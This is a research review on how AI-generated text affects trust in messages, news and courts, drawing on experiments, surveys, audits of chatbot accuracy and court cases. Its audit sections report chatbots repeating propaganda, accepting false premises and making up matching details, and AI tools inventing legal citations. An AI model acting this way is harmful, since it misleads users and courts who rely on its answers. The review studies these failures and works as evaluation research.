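|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | +0.39 |
| Alex or a chatbot might have written it | +0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who were told nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as readers who believed Alex had written every word. Raising the possibility that Alex had used a chatbot lowered the score by 0.30. To estimate how likely the uncertain readers thought AI use was, Zhu and Molnar treated those readers' impression as a weighted average of the impressions of readers who were sure Alex had used AI and readers who were sure Alex had not.

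p = (impression if human − impression if uncertain) / (impression if human − impression if AI)

This gives 19.4 per cent. The calculation assumes that people weigh the two possibilities evenly, but they may give Alex the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation seems worse than being a little naive.

Zhu and Molnar think even the uncertain readers were not suspicious enough, since 46 per cent of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But the share of messages was probably lower, because participants had done so on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or 16 per cent of days, and presumably not for every message they sent on those days. A suspicion of 19 per cent may therefore have been about right, or even too high, among readers alerted to the possibility. The lack of suspicion among readers who heard nothing about AI is more striking.

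This lack of suspicion also seems fairly stable. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment seven months later gave the same result with 654 new participants. They read a social media post, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, or a dating profile. Molnar reported in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than people who rarely or never did.

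These results count against the prediction that suspicion spreads by itself as machine-written text becomes more common. People who regularly send AI-written messages have good reason to know that others might too, but they apparently don't think of it while reading. Levine's idea of a trigger explains this better than the rival theory that people make an educated guess about each message. However, Zhu and Molnar measured impressions of the sender, not belief in the message's claims, so readers could have liked Alex and still doubted those claims.

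In some settings, people do become suspicious without a researcher raising the possibility of AI. The Amazon customers in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* made their accusations unprompted, and Molnar told Dolan that part of a university teacher's job is now watching for AI. Once readers are suspicious, they may pay less attention to content. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people reading research summaries of uncertain authorship looked for robotic phrases and words such as "delve" instead of judging the science. Telling them that a model had been involved raised their trust, although disclosure labels have lowered trust in many other experiments. Suspicion may therefore spread gradually to settings where people have learned to expect AI, without affecting other kinds of message.

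### Calling a true story fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments that tested for the liar's dividend Chesney and Citron predicted. The experiments ran between February 2021 and November 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned, from text or video, about a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as fake. One version stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents.

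After a text report, the first version of the false denial raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21, averaged over the relevant experiments. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of participants declined to support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent after a false denial. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that the success of such denials depends mainly on partisanship. Blaming opponents raised support most among the politician's own side, by 0.28 standard deviations, but also raised it by 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

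After a video, the denials helped the politician in only one of four comparisons, with a gain of 0.14 standard deviations when the politician blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections. This fits Rini's argument that recordings keep testimony honest, and the older point that anybody can type anything. But part of the difference between video and text may come from the wording of the denials. After a video, the politician had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, while after a text report the politician only had to say that the story was untrue. Video generators have also improved greatly since 2022, so a video may now be easier to dismiss.

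It is less clear that the denials worked because people worry about fakes. In one experiment, calling the story fake raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but the 0.06 difference between calling it fake and a plain denial was not statistically significant. A politician who says "I never said that" may therefore do nearly as well. People also did not always believe the denial. In the experiment with the most direct question, the share who believed that the politician had made the remark fell from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent, but earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no significant fall. Some participants may instead have liked that the politician fought back.

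The false denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, so a single lie of this kind does not seem to make people doubt other reports. Schiff and colleagues did not vary how much participants knew about AI, so they did not test whether learning about fakes makes a false denial work better.

### Suspicion outside the laboratory

Making readers suspicious while keeping the text the same works well for measuring how much suspicion lowers their ratings of a sender, but it doesn't measure how often readers become suspicious outside experiments. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, readers who thought AI use was possible rated the sender, Alex, 0.26 points lower than readers who thought Alex had written everything. If people had the same suspicion about one message in ten, the average rating would fall by less than 0.03 points, too little for most surveys to detect. The senders of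 the suspected messages would still be rated 0.26 points lower, whether or not they had used AI.

Participants also had little at stake. None of them had to sleep in the host's spare room or leave a child with the nanny. Someone who did might read the message more warily or ask for references. Molnar told Dolan that he and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes and bad personal experiences each make people more vigilant.

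For fluent false text, a bad experience is a more important source of suspicion than being told about AI. Participants in these experiments became suspicious because a researcher told them something about AI, not because a convincing falsehood had deceived them. In Costello's experiments, people whom a chatbot had misled trusted AI slightly more afterwards, because they hadn't yet found out. Someone who acts on an invented answer and later discovers the mistake might stop trusting that chatbot, all chatbots or strangers in general, which would be very different kinds of harm. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow people for some time after the discovery and observe what they read and believe. A field experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper, comes closer to this than a single questionnaire session.

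## Field studies and surveys of trust

People's behaviour sometimes contradicts what they say about trust. In a field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a quiz about AI images made readers trust the news slightly less, but they visited the newspaper's website more often and cancelled fewer subscriptions. On a freelance marketplace, employers largely stopped rewarding well-written proposals once anyone could generate one with a language model. American surveys show falling trust in news organisations and the government, but they cannot establish how much of the fall, if any, is due to AI.

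### A newspaper quiz about AI images

For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email and 1 per cent of website visitors by pop-up to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had generated the left one, the right one, both or neither. The other half, the control group, saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they showed.

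Readers who took the AI quiz got 28 per cent of the answers right, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The control group got 88 per cent right. Everyone then answered questions about disinformation and trust, and the researchers matched about 6,000 participants to the newspaper's records of visits and subscriptions.

The AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, from about 5.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Trust fell by much less. Average trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* dropped from 2.91 to 2.89 out of 3. Trust in public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok fell by similarly small amounts, between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations each. An index of trust in all these sources fell by 0.09 standard deviations, which Campante and colleagues round to 0.1 in their summary. Readers became slightly more doubtful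 both of sources they trusted and of sources they already distrusted, which suggests a general loss of trust.

But people who had taken the AI version of the quiz also used the newspaper more. In the three days after the quiz, they made 2.5 per cent more daily visits than the control group, or about one extra visit for every three readers over the three days. The difference then faded and was not statistically significant from the sixth day on. After five months, about 3 per cent of the AI group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4 per cent of the control group. The gap was 1.1 percentage points, which means roughly a third fewer cancellations. However, that is only about 35 people, and the true difference could plausibly be between 0.3 and 2.1 points.

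Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which reliable news becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. Suppose a newspaper gets 5 stories in 100 wrong and a social media feed gets 20 wrong. AI fakes then add 20 errors to the feed, but the newspaper's editors catch all but 2 of them, so the newspaper now gets 7 stories wrong and the feed 40. A reader has reason to trust the newspaper a little less but rely on it more, because it used to make a quarter as many errors as the feed and now makes about a sixth as many. If the editors caught none of the fakes, the newspaper would get 25 stories wrong and lose most of its relative advantage over the feed.

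In the model, an outlet's inaccuracy is the variance of its reports around the truth. AI adds Δ to the variance of an ordinary outlet but only αΔ to that of a trustworthy one, where α is between 0 and 1. Demand for the trustworthy outlet grows only if α is small enough, so that outlet has to be good at keeping fakes out.

Some details fit this explanation. Readers with little interest in politics became more concerned than those with a strong interest, and only the less interested readers made significantly more visits to political and business news. Visits to sports articles did not change. The effects were also larger among people who found the quiz hard, though they may also have differed from the others in other ways. But the quiz may have worked partly as an advertisement, since it showed readers that the newspaper could tell which pictures were real. It also did not increase how much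 readers said they would pay for news.

The experiment's public registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), lists trust, browsing and subscriptions as outcomes but does not specify how many days of browsing would count. The increase in visits shrinks over longer periods, to about 1.5 per cent over 14 days. A February 2026 survey of a different sample found no effect on concern or on trust in any of the sources. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper.

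The experiment used pictures, so it offers only indirect evidence about text. About 94 per cent of participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and nearly all of them trusted it before the quiz. Somebody without a trusted source might respond to the same quiz by reading less news. The researchers also did not measure how critically people read the extra articles. Kuhle's model also predicts that readers turn to established names, but in the model they stop checking what those names publish.

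Putting AI pictures next to the news seems to have less effect. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. On average, the choice of picture had little effect on demand for the outlet's newsletter, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from. The German readers had just failed a test on the subject, which gave them a much stronger reason to think about AI.

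### Proposals on a freelance marketplace

An employer choosing between unfamiliar freelancers has less information than a newspaper reader who can rely on a familiar name. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers advertise single tasks and workers reply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

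Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, a considerable advantage when most prices were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because the workers who wrote them had generally put in more effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. The proposals were therefore signals of the kind Spence described.

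Afterwards, the advantage of a tailored proposal fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with it, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

These records of what people did cannot show how the loss of the signal changed who got hired, because language models may also have made freelancers more productive or changed the kinds of task that employers outsource. To separate these effects, Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market using data from before language models. They then simulated the same market without written proposals, so that employers saw only prices and profile information such as a worker's reputation on the site.

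| Outcome | Simulated change without proposals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth of workers | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' overall benefit | −4% |
| Employers' overall benefit | Less than +1% |

Able workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs. When employers cannot recognise ability, they give more weight to price, and able workers find it harder to compete. Employers hire weaker workers but also pay less, so on balance they lose little.

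The 19 per cent figure is an estimate of what would happen if proposals became useless as a signal of ability and nobody adapted. Employers could adapt by, for instance, giving applicants a short paid test. Galdin and Silbert had to infer each worker's ability from the price and the effort behind the proposal. They found that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability, which suggests that reputation would be a poor replacement for the proposal. But if some able workers never bothered to write careful proposals, the model would underestimate their ability and overestimate what employers lose without the signal.

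Employers relied less on proposals because the proposals had become less informative, which could happen without any of them containing a false statement. The employers' loss of trust was justified, but it would still hurt a good programmer who writes every word herself.

### Accusations in book reviews

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon customers' accusations that books were machine-written. In February and March 2026, Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of bestsellers in eight categories. A language model identified 38 reviews (4.4 per cent) that made this accusation, and Dibia checked them by hand. The sample favours harsh reviews that other customers had found helpful, so it cannot show what share of all readers are suspicious.

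Thirteen of the accusations came from the 37 reviews of books about generative AI, a rate of 35 per cent, compared with less than 6 per cent in every other category. A book's subject seems to affect how customers explain their disappointment. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0 per cent of those in the three AI categories also blamed AI, compared with 4.4 per cent of those for books on gardening, history and self-help. Levine would probably call the subject a trigger, but books about AI may also be more likely to contain machine-written text.

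At least two of the accusations were wrong, because the books dated from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Accusations against some gardening books were more convincing, because customers had noticed AI-generated pictures or found no sign that the author existed. One customer complained that a guide to herbs had photographs of the wrong plants.

Factual errors were the main evidence in only two of the 36 reviews with a clear accusation. Writing style was the main evidence in eight and shallow content in seven, while another seven contained no evidence. Some customers mistakenly treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, as did the non-users in Russell's study.

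The accusations had no visible effect on a book's position in the bestseller lists. Accused books had a median rank of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7.0 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The book with the most accusations averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews, even though half of the 18 critical reviews Dibia collected for it called it machine-written. The study covered only bestsellers, however, so it could not include any books that suspicion had kept off the lists.

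### Trust in news and government over time

Surveys reach many people who never take a newspaper quiz or write a review. Since 2016, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked adults how much they trust the information they get from national news organisations, local news organisations and social media sites. *How Americans' trust in information from news organizations and social media sites* describes the results up to September 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,195 people. The table shows the share with "some" or "a lot of" trust. It includes figures from the same report that Claremont McKenna College quotes.

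| Source and group | 2016 | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National news, all adults | 76% | 67% | 56% |
| Local news, all adults | 82% | 80% | 70% |
| National news, Republicans | 70% | 53% | 44% |

AI does not explain the timing of these changes very well. Republicans' trust in national news was lowest in 2021, at 35 per cent, before ChatGPT appeared. By March 2025, more than two years after its release, it had risen to 53 per cent. Trust then fell in only six months, in both parties and every age group. That fall could reflect political events, the conduct of news organisations, AI or a mixture of these.

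According to Pew Research Center's *Young Adults and the Future of News* (2025), Americans under 30 now trust information from social media as much as information from national news organisations. This change began before ChatGPT. The World Economic Forum (2022) republished earlier Pew figures in which young adults' trust in social media was only 6 percentage points below their trust in national news, the smallest gap in any age group since 2016. Social media might seem more exposed to fluent false text than newspapers, because anyone can post there, usually without an editor's check. If AI were driving people from social media to reliable newspapers, as Campante's model suggests it could, the gap should have widened. Other influences may have hidden such an effect, and Pew has changed the wording of the question over the years.

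Trust in official information has fallen too. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,036 American adults in July and August 2026. Sixteen per cent had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust in federal information about health care, down from 26 per cent in 2024. The share fell from 25 to 15 per cent for information about jobs and unemployment, and from 22 to 13 per cent for elections and politics. A new president took office between the two surveys, which is at least as plausible an explanation as AI.

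Platforms also changed how they moderate posts in the same period. Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *On the same page?*, mention that in January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chose notes written by users as its only method of moderating disinformation. If Facebook users now trust posts less, they may be reacting to weaker moderation, to more machine-written posts or to both. Researchers cannot tell which from a survey that measures only how much users trust social media.

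To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to ask the same question, before and after, of similar groups of people who had read different amounts of machine-written text. Such groups are hard to find when the technology reaches a whole country at about the same time, and people who avoid chatbots probably differ from users in age, education and politics. Random assignment to quizzes avoids this problem in the newspaper experiment, but a four-minute quiz is a much weaker influence than several years of reading online.

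None of these surveys asked about messages from strangers, such as an email from an unknown applicant or a stranger's account of a flood. People might trust newspapers and government less for political reasons but treat strangers' messages as before, or they might become warier of strangers without changing their answers about newspapers.

### Why worry is not the same as distrust

Many surveys ask people whether AI or false information worries them. In the 2026 AP-NORC survey, 47 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about how AI would affect the way they get information, and 11 per cent were more excited than concerned. Nine per cent had high confidence in the accuracy of information from AI, chatbots or search results, and 49 per cent had little or none.

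*A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, in which 60 per cent said they read the summaries that search engines generate with AI. In the same survey, 49 per cent used chatbots and 40 per cent thought AI would harm society, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Reading a summary does not prove that someone trusts it, because it appears above the other results whether or not the reader wants it, and the reader may check what it says. But people who express little confidence in AI may still rely on it when they are in a hurry.

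Worry and trust can also change independently. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* is an annual international survey of people who read news online. The Philippine fact-checking organisation Vera Files reports that in the 2026 edition, overall trust in news fell to 28 per cent in the Philippines. But the share of Filipinos concerned about what is real and fake online barely changed, from 67 to 66 per cent. Trust in most individual news outlets was also stable, between the high 50s and mid-60s. Apparently, people can lose trust in news in general and still trust the outlets they know. In the German experiment, by contrast, concern rose about three times as much as trust fell.

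Some of the worry about false information is that it will mislead other people. heise online's *Europeans* describes a survey of 12,086 voters in 12 European countries in spring 2025 by the Vodafone Institute, a telecommunications company's think tank. In it, 39 per cent saw a large risk that fake news would manipulate others, but only 18 per cent saw such a risk for themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey, Americans were likewise far more confident in their own ability to check news than in other people's. People who think only others are gullible may worry a lot without changing how they read.

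In the Vodafone Institute's survey, 53 per cent also agreed that editorial reporting had become more important because of the current situation. This resembles what the German newspaper readers did, but agreeing that journalism matters more is much easier than paying for a subscription.

People's impressions of how much falsehood they meet may be unreliable too. Simon, Altay and Mercier concluded that the average internet user consumes very little misinformation, but only 10 per cent of Americans in a Pew survey of August 2025, republished by SSRS, said they rarely or never came across inaccurate news. These findings could both be true, because people may count biased or careless reporting as inaccurate. But some people may also overestimate how much of the news is false. A survey of how many people are worried would not reveal this mistake, because people with well-founded worries and people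 with exaggerated ones would give the same answer.

### What experts expect

People who work against disinformation are also worried, though many think some of the alarm is exaggerated. Weikmann and colleagues surveyed 47 academics, 29 fact checkers and 16 journalists between January and May 2025, recruiting them mainly through a European network that advises on disinformation policy. Ninety per cent agreed that AI-generated disinformation will cause confusion about what is real and fake, and 69 per cent agreed that it will undermine democratic debate. Most also agreed that AI-generated disinformation is part of the moral panics that often accompany new technologies, while 33 per cent disagreed.

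Journalists agreed most strongly that people will stop believing anything they see, averaging 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.9 for academics and 4.6 for fact checkers. Fact checkers were also the most confident in their ability to deal with AI-generated disinformation. They may be less worried because checking claims has taught them that most fakes can be exposed, or because they underestimate how people without their tools and training will react. The survey included only 16 journalists, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

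These answers are predictions by people who work on disinformation, not measurements of what readers believe. The survey also defined disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads intentionally, so it left out a chatbot's mistaken answer to an ordinary question.

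## Audits of AI assistants, and cases where nobody checked

Several organisations have tested how often chatbots give false answers to questions about the news. The error rates they found range from under 5 per cent to just over 80 per cent, mainly because they asked different kinds of question and counted different things as errors. One database lists more than 1,500 court cases involving material that AI invented, typically citations that nobody had looked up.

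### Ordinary questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) comes closest to measuring what people get when they ask a chatbot about current events. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC, involving 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions were based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and all four assistants could search the web.

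Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated fact from opinion, and whether it added opinions that weren't in its sources. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Overall, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant issue.

The 45 per cent figure could include true answers, because an answer could be counted just for giving no direct link. Sourcing was the most common problem, significant in 31 per cent of answers. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20 per cent. The appendix also gives separate counts for factual accuracy, which add up to 464 answers with significant errors, or 17 per cent.

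Many of the errors came from outdated information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Gemini made a stranger error when a Finnish journalist asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It replied that none had been and suggested that the journalist might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

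The topic made a large difference. Excluding problems with sourcing, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and want regulators to act. But they made the test easier in some ways. They temporarily removed the technical blocks that stop AI companies from accessing their articles, and chose questions about topics they had covered. They also had to set the questions well in advance, which left out most breaking news.

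The BBC had run a smaller version in December 2024, and the share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's results fell from 51 per cent then to 37 per cent by mid-2025. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31 to 25 per cent. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones. But the questions also changed, and the second round had only 237 answers. By July 2026 the companies had updated their assistants several times, but the EBU was still citing the 45 per cent figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

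These results matter for the argument that demand limits how much misinformation people read, because free chatbots in mid-2025 quite often gave misleading answers to ordinary questions. The study cannot show what share of people's reading consists of such answers, because it weighted its 30 questions equally even though people ask some much more often than others.

An AI assistant's errors may also damage trust in the news source it misrepresents, much as Airbnb hosts lost trust when people wrongly suspected them of using AI. When a journalist asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as the broadcaster's reporting. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, though people do not always predict their own reactions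 well.

Readers are unlikely to identify false answers on their own. Journalists who took part in the audit said that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because the links often led to pages that did not support the claim.

### When the question contains the falsehood

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests how chatbots respond to false claims that are spreading online. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten claims and put each to a chatbot in three ways. The first is a neutral question about the claim, the second assumes the claim is true and asks for more detail, and the third is written as if by someone who wants to spread it. The analysts then record whether each of the chatbot's 30 answers debunks the claim, repeats it or does neither.

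The two tests rank the same assistants very differently. The table compares the EBU's results with NewsGuard's August 2025 results, which come from Euronews (2025). The factual-error column uses the counts in the EBU's appendix.

| Assistant | EBU: any significant issue | EBU: significant sourcing issue | EBU: significant factual error | NewsGuard: repeated false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 40% |
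| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | About 35% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 17% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 47% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall score in the EBU's study but the fewest significant factual errors, and it was the least likely of these four assistants to repeat the false claims NewsGuard tested. Perplexity had the best overall score in the EBU's study but did worst of the four in NewsGuard's test, so someone choosing an assistant could reach opposite conclusions from the two headline figures. Model updates may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT between the two tests.

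*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports NewsGuard's best-known finding, that the average rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18 to 35 per cent between August 2024 and August 2025. Over the same period, chatbots stopped declining to answer. If the remaining answers are counted as debunks, the debunk rate in August 2025 was 65 per cent.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
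|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no real answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots therefore both corrected and repeated more falsehoods. NewsGuard's (2025) broader "fail rate", which also counts refusals as failures, fell from 49 to 35 per cent. Whether the chatbots improved depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a false answer. If a false answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, and a refusal does neither, the net benefit per 100 prompts fell from 15 to -5. Even with equal weights, it fell from 33 to 30. A third of the prompts imitated propagandists, though, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect on ordinary readers.

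NewsGuard blames web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to propaganda sites. That is plausible, since a chatbot that cannot look anything up has more reason to decline to answer. But the companies also changed their models during the year, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of search.

The results also vary a lot from one round to the next. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a fail rate of 25 per cent, down from 40 per cent in June, but the rate was back up to 35 per cent by August. Each round tests ten claims, so a few difficult ones can change the average considerably. Claude's score of 10 per cent in August represents only three false answers. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims slightly more than 28 per cent of the time in January 2026,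 which is lower than in August 2025 but within the range of earlier months.

The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of chatbot. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* describes a NewsGuard audit of Le Chat, a chatbot made by the French company Mistral. Le Chat repeated false claims in about 10 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 60 per cent when the question assumed the claim was true, and 80 per cent when the user asked for propaganda. The overall rate in English was 50 per cent, about five times the rate for neutral questions.

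NewsGuard defends the leading and hostile prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, arguing that some people use chatbots this way. That justifies testing such prompts, but it is a weak reason to average them in equal parts with neutral questions, because nobody knows how common each kind is. The company also has a commercial interest in alarming figures, since it sells its data to AI developers and advertisers and now cites the 35 per cent rate to promote its own AI answer service.

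### Chatbots compared with search engines

Without a comparison, an error rate is weak evidence of whether chatbots make people worse informed. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare chatbots with search engines. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, and put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots and four search engines.

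The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct. In one case, pro-Kremlin outlets had blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery. When testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot rejected the premise.

For the comparison with search, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge a false story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. This standard is generous to search engines, because a user could still click on a false link on a page that passed. Even so, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines.

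The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. They debunked the false stories more than half the time overall, but Google's usually did and Bing's usually didn't. This may matter more than the chatbots' good results, because Pew's survey found that more Americans read such summaries than use chatbots. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine claims in Google's summaries had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

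Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context. The first objection is fair for estimating an everyday error rate. The second depends on whether people read far enough to find that context. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The caveat that the chatbot could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

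### A small mistake in the premise

The newest large set of accuracy scores comes from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), which tested six models between 9 and 22 February 2026. The researchers turned each day's BBC reporting in six regional services into multiple-choice questions about exact figures, names and places. The models gave 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions. Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6 per cent of the time, Grok 4 95.0 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7 per cent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

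Multiple-choice questions are easier than real use, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the models had to write their own answers. Accuracy also varied by language. The models averaged 79.3 per cent on questions in Hindi and between 88.9 and 91.3 per cent in the other five regions, so they were wrong about twice as often in Hindi.

The models understood Hindi well enough but often failed to find the Hindi article. Across all languages in the Stanford test, more than 70 per cent of errors occurred because a model found nothing relevant or answered from a different source on the same subject. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but one model answered 10 per cent after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 per cent. Hu and colleagues switched search off in their test, so the errors there did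 not come from failed searches or the wrong source.

The researchers then rewrote some of the American and Canadian questions so that each contained one small falsehood, such as a wrong attribution. Four leading models had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 55, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46 and GPT-5 19. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the audit, reports that the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise and made up matching details 64 per cent of the time.

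Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80 per cent of the false premises and Grok 4 only 59 per cent, but Grok more often found the correct facts. Access to BBC articles may partly explain this. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, while GPT-5 did so in 0.2 per cent and Claude never did. The BBC threatens legal action against AI companies that copy its articles without permission, so companies that respect its restrictions are at a disadvantage in this test. GPT-5 might do better on news from publishers it can read.

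People often misremember a name or a date when they ask about the news, so this weakness probably affects ordinary users as well as people trying to confirm a conspiracy theory. Chatbots are least reliable for the people who most need correcting, because they are more likely to confirm a false rumour to someone who half-remembers it than to someone who asks with no preconceptions.

### Invented citations in court

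Audits measure what chatbots write, but they cannot show whether anybody checks it before passing it on. Courts are a good place to look, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they cite and judges publish their decisions when something goes wrong. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which generative AI invented material, usually citations, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025) counted 87 entries in May 2025. By 4 June 2026 there were 1,545, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

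A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, recently cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI answer produced during an internet search. Looking up the case would have exposed the error, but neither the prosecutor nor her office did so before relying on it. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

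Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises other cases that the Guardian described. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In a criminal case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a victim personal statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. Authorship was as much a problem as truth in this case, because a court reads such a statement to learn how a crime has affected someone, and wording designed to produce tears is poor evidence of that, even if every fact is correct. The Court of Appeal upheld the offender's four-year sentence but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, and the police removed the officer from frontline duty.

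A check can also be too shallow. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute over legal fees in Delaware in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal principles. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Confirming that a case exists takes a minute, but confirming what the judge decided requires reading it. As chatbots get better at citing real documents, more of their errors may be false descriptions of those documents, which take longer to detect.

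A trial court in Georgia failed to catch nonexistent cases before it issued its order. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes how an appeals court sent the dispute back, partly because the invented cases kept it from properly reviewing the wife's challenge. The appeals judge could only guess that AI was responsible. He also warned of a future risk that people might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity, a form of the liar's dividend.

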